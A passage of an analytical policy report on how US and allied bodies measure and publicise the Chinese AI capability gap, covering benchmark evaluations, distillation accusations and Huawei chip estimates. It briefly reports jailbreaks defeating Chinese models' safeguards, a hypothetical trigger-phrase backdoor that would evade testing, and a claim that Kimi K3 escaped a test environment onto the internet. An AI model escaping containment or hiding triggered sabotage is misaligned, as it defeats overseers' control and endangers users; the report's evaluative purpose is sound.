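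Chinese laboratories may already assume that foreign agencies are watching them, in which case a release would teach them less. But the Soviet chargé d'affaires was also wary in 1927, and he took precautions with the wrong channel. The loss could also last much longer than the benefit. A report on one unreleased model may be out of date within months, while the informant behind it could have reported on the next several models.

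### Rebuilding the picture from open sources

Supporters of publication can reply that governments seldom need to expose these sources, because outsiders can work out much of the same information from public evidence. Harrington compares today's open sources to an intelligence service, with commercial satellites, phone cameras and social media posts in place of secret sensors. Officials could use secret intelligence to check a claim about Chinese data centres, then publish only the commercial images, building permits and company accounts that support it.

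Using open evidence in place of secret evidence can still expose a source. If officials publish a commercial photograph of an unmarked warehouse and call it a secret data centre, the owner will ask how they knew where to look. Officials could reduce this risk by surveying every large site that fits a published description, including sites they have no secret information about. The open evidence may also be weaker than the secret evidence, which would tempt officials to express more certainty than the published evidence supports.

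Where open sources give a reliable answer, a government can publish without losing much, but it adds little except official confirmation. Independent researchers could do much of the same work, and readers might trust them more. Open sources help least with unreleased models and private decisions. In those cases, a government that wants to keep its intelligence sources has to make the public claim vaguer or put the details in a classified annex.

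## Government measurements of Chinese AI models

CAISI, the US government's testing body, has published at least six assessments of Chinese models since September 2025, and British and Japanese institutes have published their own. Their estimates of the capability lag range from about four to eight months, and much of the difference comes from what they chose to test.

### CAISI's reports so far

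In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first on 30 September 2025. CAISI had compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The best American model outscored the DeepSeek models on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI did not yet express the capability gap in months.

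In December CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's best model. Kimi scored 93.1 per cent on a set of mathematics contest problems, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5, but 40 per cent on a set of hacking exercises where GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent.

The first estimate of the gap expressed in months came in May 2026, when CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

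| Published | Chinese model | Tests | Finding | Days since the model's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Behind American models on almost every one | Not given |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 benchmarks and a censorship test | China's best at its release, but behind the leading American models | 36 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind | Not given |
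| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Overall like GPT-5.2; in cyber skills like Opus 4.6 | 31 |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (jointly with the UK) | 2 cyber tests | Well below the newest American models | 7 |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | The most cyber-capable open-weight model | 34 |

A month's delay matters when the lag is only a few months. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai, on 8 July and published the result on 17 July. The full report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so someone edited it after the stated date. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before publication, and within a week CAISI reported that K3 had better cyber skills than GLM-5.2.

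*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was produced quickly because its scope was narrow. Moonshot had not yet released the model's parameters, and the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few cyber evaluations. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the other test, a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success.

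### From test scores to months

CAISI adapts a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model therefore has an even chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chooses all the ability and difficulty values together so that the predicted probabilities best match the recorded successes and failures. The May estimate used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older ones. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

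On that scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times (10^(460/400)) as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

To convert a score gap into months, one finds an earlier American model with the same ability and compares release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so the lag was about six months. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 resembled Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

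CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's successive best models. The horizontal distance between the lines is the typical lag, which was again about eight months in May.

Random error in the scores is small by comparison. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. American models gained roughly 460 points in the about eight months between GPT-5, which V4 Pro resembled, and GPT-5.5, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks of progress. The dispute between DeepSeek and CAISI was over a difference of six months, so more runs of the same tests would not have settled it.

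A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability, which can widen while the lag stays the same. GLM-5.2 matched the American cyber skills of four months earlier, but American models had improved sharply in those four months. In CAISI's July report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent.

### Why the estimates differ

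The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only cyber skills, and it finds a shorter lag than CAISI finds overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because both open-weight models tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese. AISI found them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The earlier range comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't fully verify that the gap has narrowed.

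AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before. The models fell further behind on the simulated company network that AISI and CAISI later used for Kimi K3, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking, so the headline range understates DeepSeek's lag. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

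The choice of tests has a large effect even within one report. These percentages come from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (CAISI's own unpublished software test) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
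| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics problems have become too easy to separate these models, and anyone who used only them would conclude that China had caught up.

CAISI also changed its tests between reports. In May it gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was the only test listed in that field and may have counted for as much as a fifth of the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 46 per cent of the puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 79 per cent. The July report had no abstract reasoning test. The gap fell from eight months for DeepSeek in May to six for GLM-5.2 in July, which may be due partly to real progress and partly to the removal of the puzzles.

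The measured gap also depends on which American models are chosen for comparison. In CAISI's report of 17 July, GLM-5.2 trailed the best American model on ExploitBench by 36 points. Six days later, in the report on Kimi K3, it trailed the leading American models by 52 points, according to averages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's own score had risen from 21 to 24, presumably because the testers ran it differently, but the American average had risen to 76.

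For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests. This is the right way to compare the countries' technical skill, but it overstates what a criminal would gain by choosing an American model, since the public versions have the filters and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's safeguards test.

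Price also complicates the comparison. At advertised rates, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although repeated attempts won't help if DeepSeek always gets stuck at the same step.

Commercial estimates often use percentages instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent by October. Such gaps shrink automatically as a test gets too easy. A model that scores 94 per cent is only three points behind one that scores 97, but it fails twice as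 often.

### Disputes over tests and tone

In the announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI belongs to his department, which also promotes American industry, so readers had reason to wonder whether it had picked the tests to support his claim. The scores did show a clear American lead in software and cyber tasks. But the same announcement reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, which suggests that users saw some value in them.

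In May 2026, CAISI responded to the charge of selection by saying that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and had not chosen them by their results. Outsiders can't verify that unless CAISI publishes the list before testing. The difference between its figures and DeepSeek's can also be explained without bad faith by either. DeepSeek reported benchmarks it had selected, as companies do, while CAISI included unpublished tests whose questions DeepSeek could not have trained on. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* based its headline on CAISI's figure but also reported DeepSeek's.

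Keeping a test unpublished protects against cheating but prevents sceptics from repeating it. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the unpublished PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek trained on public questions, or because PortBench measures a harder skill. An independent laboratory with access to PortBench could investigate, and CAISI has promised to describe the test in more detail.

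Other details favour CAISI. It reproduced the companies' own scores on some public tests to check that it was running the models properly. For GLM-5.2 it used a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. Its cost findings also suggest that it was not only trying to disparage Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that a comparable American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

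CAISI's omissions are harder to defend. Its reports of September and December 2025 included tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results, although the AI Action Plan specifically asked for them. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why. He also cited press reports that the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing some assessments, and noted that the office had lost two leaders since April, one after four days.

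If those press reports are right, CAISI has published its assessments selectively, and outsiders don't know what the missing ones found. The missing censorship results were easy to notice only because earlier reports had included them. Readers would not notice if CAISI withheld results from a type of test it had never published.

Chinese commentators object to such measurements in general. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, translates a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The think tank estimated that China was three to twelve months behind and wanted the government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Huxiu's editors warned readers that the text reflected American projections rather than objective facts, and that talk of "security threats" served to lobby for action against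 China. The warning about motives is fair, but it does not show that the test scores are wrong, and Chinese laboratories can rerun any tests that are public.

### What intelligence agencies have published

The annual threat assessments contain nothing this precise. The 2025 American edition said that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and noted a boom in Chinese generative models. The 2026 edition was no more specific. Neither indicates whether China was two months or twenty months behind. Statements this broad also protect the intelligence agencies from being proved wrong by a new model.

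In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, according to officials, Chinese and Japanese models had gained ground faster than the agencies expected. The agencies have not published their mistaken forecasts, so there is no way to tell how far off they were. CAISI's errors would be much easier to find because its reports give scores and dates.

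Some Asian intelligence services have published their own tests of Chinese chatbots, mostly of behavior rather than capability. In February 2025 South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that DeepSeek's app collected users' typing patterns. It also said that the app described kimchi as Korean when asked in Korean but as Chinese when asked in Chinese, which anyone could check by installing the app. Taiwan's National Security Bureau inspected five Chinese chatbots in November 2025 and warned about the personal data they collected and the political slant of their answers.

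On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that found its ability to write attack code was more than double that of the previous model, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It is the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments, where the American testing office now appears as CAISSI.

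Private testers have examined GLM-5.3 too. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still short of the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in that conclusion, but CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute also found the model unusually good at cyberattacks for an open one. Agreement between four separate testers is better evidence than a classified report would be, because each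 examined its own copy of the model.

### Beyond the testers' reach

For released models, tests can largely replace secret intelligence on capability. Tests are much less informative about what laboratories have internally, because companies have a capability before they release it. Companies hold models back for safety checks, for commercial reasons, or to use them privately first. The lag between laboratories is therefore the lag between releases, plus the time the American company held its model back, minus the time the Chinese company did.

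For GLM-5.2, the lag between releases was about six months. The lag between the laboratories also depends on how long each company held its model before release. Hypothetically, if OpenAI held GPT-5.2 for three months and Z.ai held its model for one, the lag between the laboratories was about eight months. If OpenAI waited one month and Z.ai four, it was about three. The companies know the actual waiting times, but the US government would probably need secret intelligence to learn Z.ai's.

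Testers can also miss behaviour they don't think to provoke. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. For example, a model that wrote faulty code only when it saw a particular phrase would pass every test described here. If the model is open-weight, other people can still look for such behaviour after the official testers have finished. Khanna writes in his letter that in August, weeks after the British and American report, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet.

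A test score also cannot show where a company got its chips, whether it distilled an American model, or whether the Chinese army uses its model.

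## Official accusations and production figures about Chinese AI

CAISI publishes its scores together with its method, which others can criticise. American officials have also made one-off claims about Chinese AI to support sanctions, a bill or an export decision, and these are much harder for outsiders to check. The most important claims are about where Chinese models get their abilities and how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei can make.

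### Three accusations in seven months

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, soon said there was substantial evidence that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI declined to describe its evidence when Fortune (2025) asked. Anthropic, which also had a stake in the matter, published detailed figures a year later. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

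In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, using tens of thousands of accounts. The State Department then sent a cable telling diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies Anthropic had named. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article that favors sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, conceded soon afterwards that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the companies whose models had been targeted.

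On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and named the American models each of the six companies had used. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far.

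Two House committees went further in a report on 20 November. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and had received classified briefings. One of the report's five findings begins, "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report has a classified annex, so the public can't tell how much of the evidence for that claim is secret.

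These documents contain several different claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Support | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers distill American models | Counts of accounts and exchanges; Chinese papers and patents | American AI companies; Chinese researchers |
| Six companies used particular American models | A list of models for each company | The three agencies |
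| DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading | DeepSeek's own technical report | DeepSeek |
| The Chinese government was "likely" aware | Inference | The three agencies |
| Distillation is the "core" of these companies' development | The scale and sophistication of the campaigns | The three agencies |
| "Much" of China's apparent progress rests on it | The advisory, talks with AI developers, classified briefings | The two committees |

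The claim that distillation happens is well supported. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, called the evidence strong in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Some of the evidence doesn't depend on American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found several institutions with military links using the outputs of American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reached a similar conclusion from dozens of papers. Anyone who reads Chinese can check those documents, but they mostly show what researchers and institutes did and don't prove the accusations against the six companies.

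The official documents add less independent confirmation than their number suggests. The companies complained first, the memo repeated the substance of their complaint, the advisory cited industry disclosures, and the committees drew on both the advisory and the companies. All four sources may therefore rest on the same company logs. The agencies may well have had their own intelligence too, but outsiders would need the logs or the secret reports to check the list of models.

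### Details that don't fit

Some of the advisory's claims about DeepSeek are puzzling. SecureWorld and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* both report that the agencies linked DeepSeek's R1 and an earlier model to a list of American models that included Grok 4. SecureWorld's list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions. The press accounts omit that distinction, even if the agencies drew it, and readers could easily conclude that DeepSeek built R1, the model that shook the stock market, by copying systems that did not yet exist.

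The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure did mislead many people, although DeepSeek had said in its technical report that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies were right that the total cost was higher, but they didn't show how much of the difference was due to distillation.

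The agencies said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helps build open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that, given the dates, Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. He has no access to Moonshot's training records, and the agencies may have seen something he hasn't. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but got little out of it.

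The government's cautious claim about Beijing's role became stronger as others repeated it. The advisory said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". "Likely" is a hedge, and awareness is much less than direction, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out. CyberScoop summarized the advisory as saying that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. By November the committees' chairmen were writing that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

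### How much is "much"?

The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to distill a model, but not how much it gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, analyses Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek made about 150,000 of the exchanges, under 1 per cent, which Lambert expected to have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot made 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (pieces of text) per exchange, the two could together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens.

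That is a lot for the later stages of training, one of which took Lambert's own team about 20 billion tokens, but little compared with the trillions of words that laboratories use to train a leading model from scratch. The advisory's phrase "billions of tokens" therefore doesn't settle the question. Lambert concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model but was not a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities. He thinks distillation is becoming less important because the best models now learn a great deal by trial and error, which each laboratory has to run on its own model.

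Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the best case for the committees' finding. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Chinese models have not fallen far behind. Epoch AI considered three ways poorer laboratories might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying published ones, and training on a rival's outputs. It found the third most convincing and guessed from patchy evidence that it could make computing power go several times as far, but doubted that this would close a tenfold gap. Narrow skills are easier to transfer. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller open model, the copy scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, and 62 per cent on graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72.

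If Epoch AI is roughly right, a few Chinese companies would be noticeably further behind without distillation, and the word "much" is defensible for them. For China as a whole, the claim goes beyond the public evidence. Toner told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up, and Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also denies that it is the main driver. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) instead credits China's habit of publishing its models, which lets its companies innovate close to the frontier with limited computing power.

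The agencies justified the word "core" by arguing that the campaigns were too large and sophisticated to be a supplement. This doesn't follow, because a company might make millions of cheap requests for a modest benefit. A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American data and one without, but only the Chinese companies could run it. Outsiders may get a rougher answer if American companies block most distillation. Chinese progress should then slow sharply if the committees are right, and only briefly if their critics are right.

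Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, written after a visit to most of the leading Chinese labs, predicts a temporary setback. It says independent labs distill because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the parent's other businesses. That distinction now looks weaker because the September advisory also accused Alibaba.

The difference matters because readers who believe that Chinese progress is mostly borrowed will expect it to stop when the borrowing stops. They may support measures against distillation and neglect everything else that keeps Chinese laboratories close. Toner warned that policy based on that assumption would be mistaken, and pointed out that American companies also lose secrets to hackers and their own employees.

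Officials have given different impressions of how much distillation helps China. In April Kratsios wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Asia Times) and rest on "fragile foundations" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In September the NSA's summary, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, said that distillation let Chinese models "continually close the technology gap" and so strengthened China's military. The statements are compatible, since an inferior copy can still narrow a gap, but China looks weaker in Kratsios's account than in the NSA's. The House report gives both impressions, calling the progress "apparent" while warning that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber skills. The hacking skills of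 Z.ai's model are equally dangerous to a company under attack whether Z.ai invented or copied them.

### The Chinese replies

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). In September it described them as a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Chinese progress came from self-reliance (Lyngaas, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. DeepSeek had earlier said that V3 learned from ordinary web pages and that it had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI (Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*). This denial does not rule out unintentional training on the many web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers.

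The fullest reply is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It argues that distillation is normal practice and that Americans call it theft only when Chinese companies do it. It also notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose pirated books it had downloaded. That is a fair point about hypocrisy, but it doesn't show the accusations are false. The paper's other example is weaker. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, whereas the American companies forbid using their outputs to train competitors.

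Fudan's argument is stronger when it comes to Chinese inventions. DeepSeek has published new designs that let a model handle long texts with less computing, and a company can't obtain such a design by collecting answers from a rival's model. This shows that Chinese laboratories do more than copy, but it doesn't refute the claim that some of them also copy a lot. The laboratories could best answer that claim by disclosing their training data, which they rarely do even when they publish the finished model.

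People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) accuses Washington of selective "threat inflation" for the benefit of American industry. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in making this accusation, but some American companies also object. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate development with theft, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Companies on both sides have commercial interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic, which pressed the government to act, compete with Chinese models, and Nvidia wants to sell chips to the companies that make them.

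### Summits and bills

A bill to identify and punish distillers was introduced in the House on 15 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. Kratsios's memo appeared the next day, three weeks before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing. The September advisory came out in the month of Xi's planned visit to Washington. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then wrote that sanctions "will be on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

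The dates are consistent with a government that wanted something to bargain with, or one that was responding to the companies' complaints, which had been growing since February. A government that only wanted smooth summits would have waited. SecureWorld notes that the advisory cites two White House policy documents and considers it part of a broader administration campaign. That is a reason to examine what the advisory leaves out, though it doesn't make the listed facts wrong.

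Uren noticed a more telling omission in the April memo, which did not mention restricting chip exports. Uren considers those restrictions the most effective tool the United States has, and suspects that officials avoided the subject because a quarrel over chips could disrupt the Beijing meeting. The administration had loosened the restrictions four months earlier, after officials raised their estimate of what Huawei could make.

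### How many chips can Huawei make?

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He expected most or all of them to go to companies in China. Kessler also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China its H200, a much stronger chip than those it had been allowed to sell there before. Bloomberg then reported, citing one person familiar with the discussions, that officials had decided the sale carried less risk because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. According to the report, they also thought Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips, then its best model, in 2026.

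If "a few million" means at least two million, Huawei's capacity would have had to grow tenfold in a year. Outside estimates showed far less growth. Each 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so counts of dies are about twice the counts of finished chips.

| Source | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler's testimony, June 2025 | 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascend chips |
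| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, September 2025 | 2025 | About 800,000 Ascend chips |
| Bloomberg on Huawei's plans, September 2025 | 2026 | About 600,000 910Cs, double the 2025 output; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend chips |
| Officials' view as reported by Bloomberg, December 2025 | 2026 | A few million 910Cs |

Kessler's figure for 2025 was below the outside estimates, and the December figure for 2026 was far above them. Even if Huawei had put all 1.6 million dies into 910Cs, it would have had only 800,000 chips. The outside estimates are uncertain too, since Huawei doesn't publish its output or the share of dies that work. But they would have to be badly wrong in opposite directions for both official figures to be right.

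Kessler's number may be low partly because it counted only what Chinese factories could make, in which case 200,000 might have been reasonable. But Huawei had also obtained dies made in Taiwan, in breach of American controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei held more than two million of them, enough for about a million 910Cs. Buyers can use a chip wherever its dies were made, so a member of Congress who wanted to know how much computing power China would gain needed the larger number that included chips made from the Taiwanese dies. The stockpile doesn't justify the December estimate, because Huawei was already using up the dies.

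The claim of comparable performance was selective in another way. Officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with a leading Nvidia system. CloudMatrix matches or beats that system on some measures, but it uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72 and about four times as much electricity. A country short of chips can't build many systems that each need five times as many. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who opposed the sale, estimated that all the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 would supply about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

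Later experience also suggests that officials overrated Huawei's chips. According to Uren, DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on them, then went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release considerably. DeepSeek does use Huawei chips to run the finished model.

Each figure suited the policy at the time. The low number in June suggested that the export controls Kessler administered were working, and that Huawei had few chips to spare for foreign customers whom American companies hoped to win. The high number in December made the sale of H200s look nearly harmless, since China would soon have plenty of similar chips anyway. With Kessler's number, or even Huawei's own plan, the same sale would have looked like a large addition to China's computing power.

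This pattern doesn't prove that officials chose the numbers to fit. Different people produced them for different years, and Huawei was expanding. The way the December figure was released makes it impossible to conclude more. Kessler spoke on the record, so anyone can hold him to his figure. The December figure came from an unnamed person, without a definition, a method or any explanation of why it was so much higher than the one Congress had heard six months before.

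## Proposals for regular public reports on foreign AI

Members of Congress from both parties and researchers at two Washington think tanks want regular public reports on foreign AI. Officials never had to explain why their estimate of Huawei's output rose so steeply, because no such report put the earlier and later figures side by side.

*America Needs a "China Tech Power Report"* (Kakutani, 2025), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed a yearly public survey of Chinese technology. It would copy the Pentagon's annual report on China's armed forces, a format that goes back to *Soviet Military Power*. Three months later, James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill of the same name in August 2026.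 A separate bill from two House members, the *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), would order a National Intelligence Estimate. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls for much faster publication than any of these.

| Proposal | Who would write it | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, H.R. 6275 | Commerce Department | Within 180 days, then yearly for three years | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
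| Senate bill, S. 5382 | Commerce and State Departments | The same | The same, plus briefings for Congress |
| House bill, H.R. 6909 | Director of National Intelligence | Once, within 180 days | An estimate for Congress, with no public version required |
| Heritage | Defense and Commerce Departments, with the intelligence agencies | Yearly | Public, with a classified annex if needed |
| CNAS | Commerce Department | Within 72 hours of each major model release, and twice a year | Public, with classified findings for officials within 96 hours |

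### What the public would see

Both versions of the China AI Power Report Act list 16 subjects, from the output of chip factories to humanoid robots and Chinese regulation. Officials could put most of the answers in the classified annex. Only three items must appear in the open part:

- how many AI chips leading Chinese organisations made in the past year
- how many China will probably make in the coming year, and in which factories
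- how far, and in what ways, Chinese AI technology has spread to other countries, including the United States

The bills require benchmark scores for the Chinese models that matter most to national security, an evaluation of those models' skill at cyberattacks, biology and AI research, and a comparison with the best American models. But officials could keep all of this secret. The bills also give priority to technology that companies have not yet released or disclosed, so the classified annex might cover the models the public knows least about.

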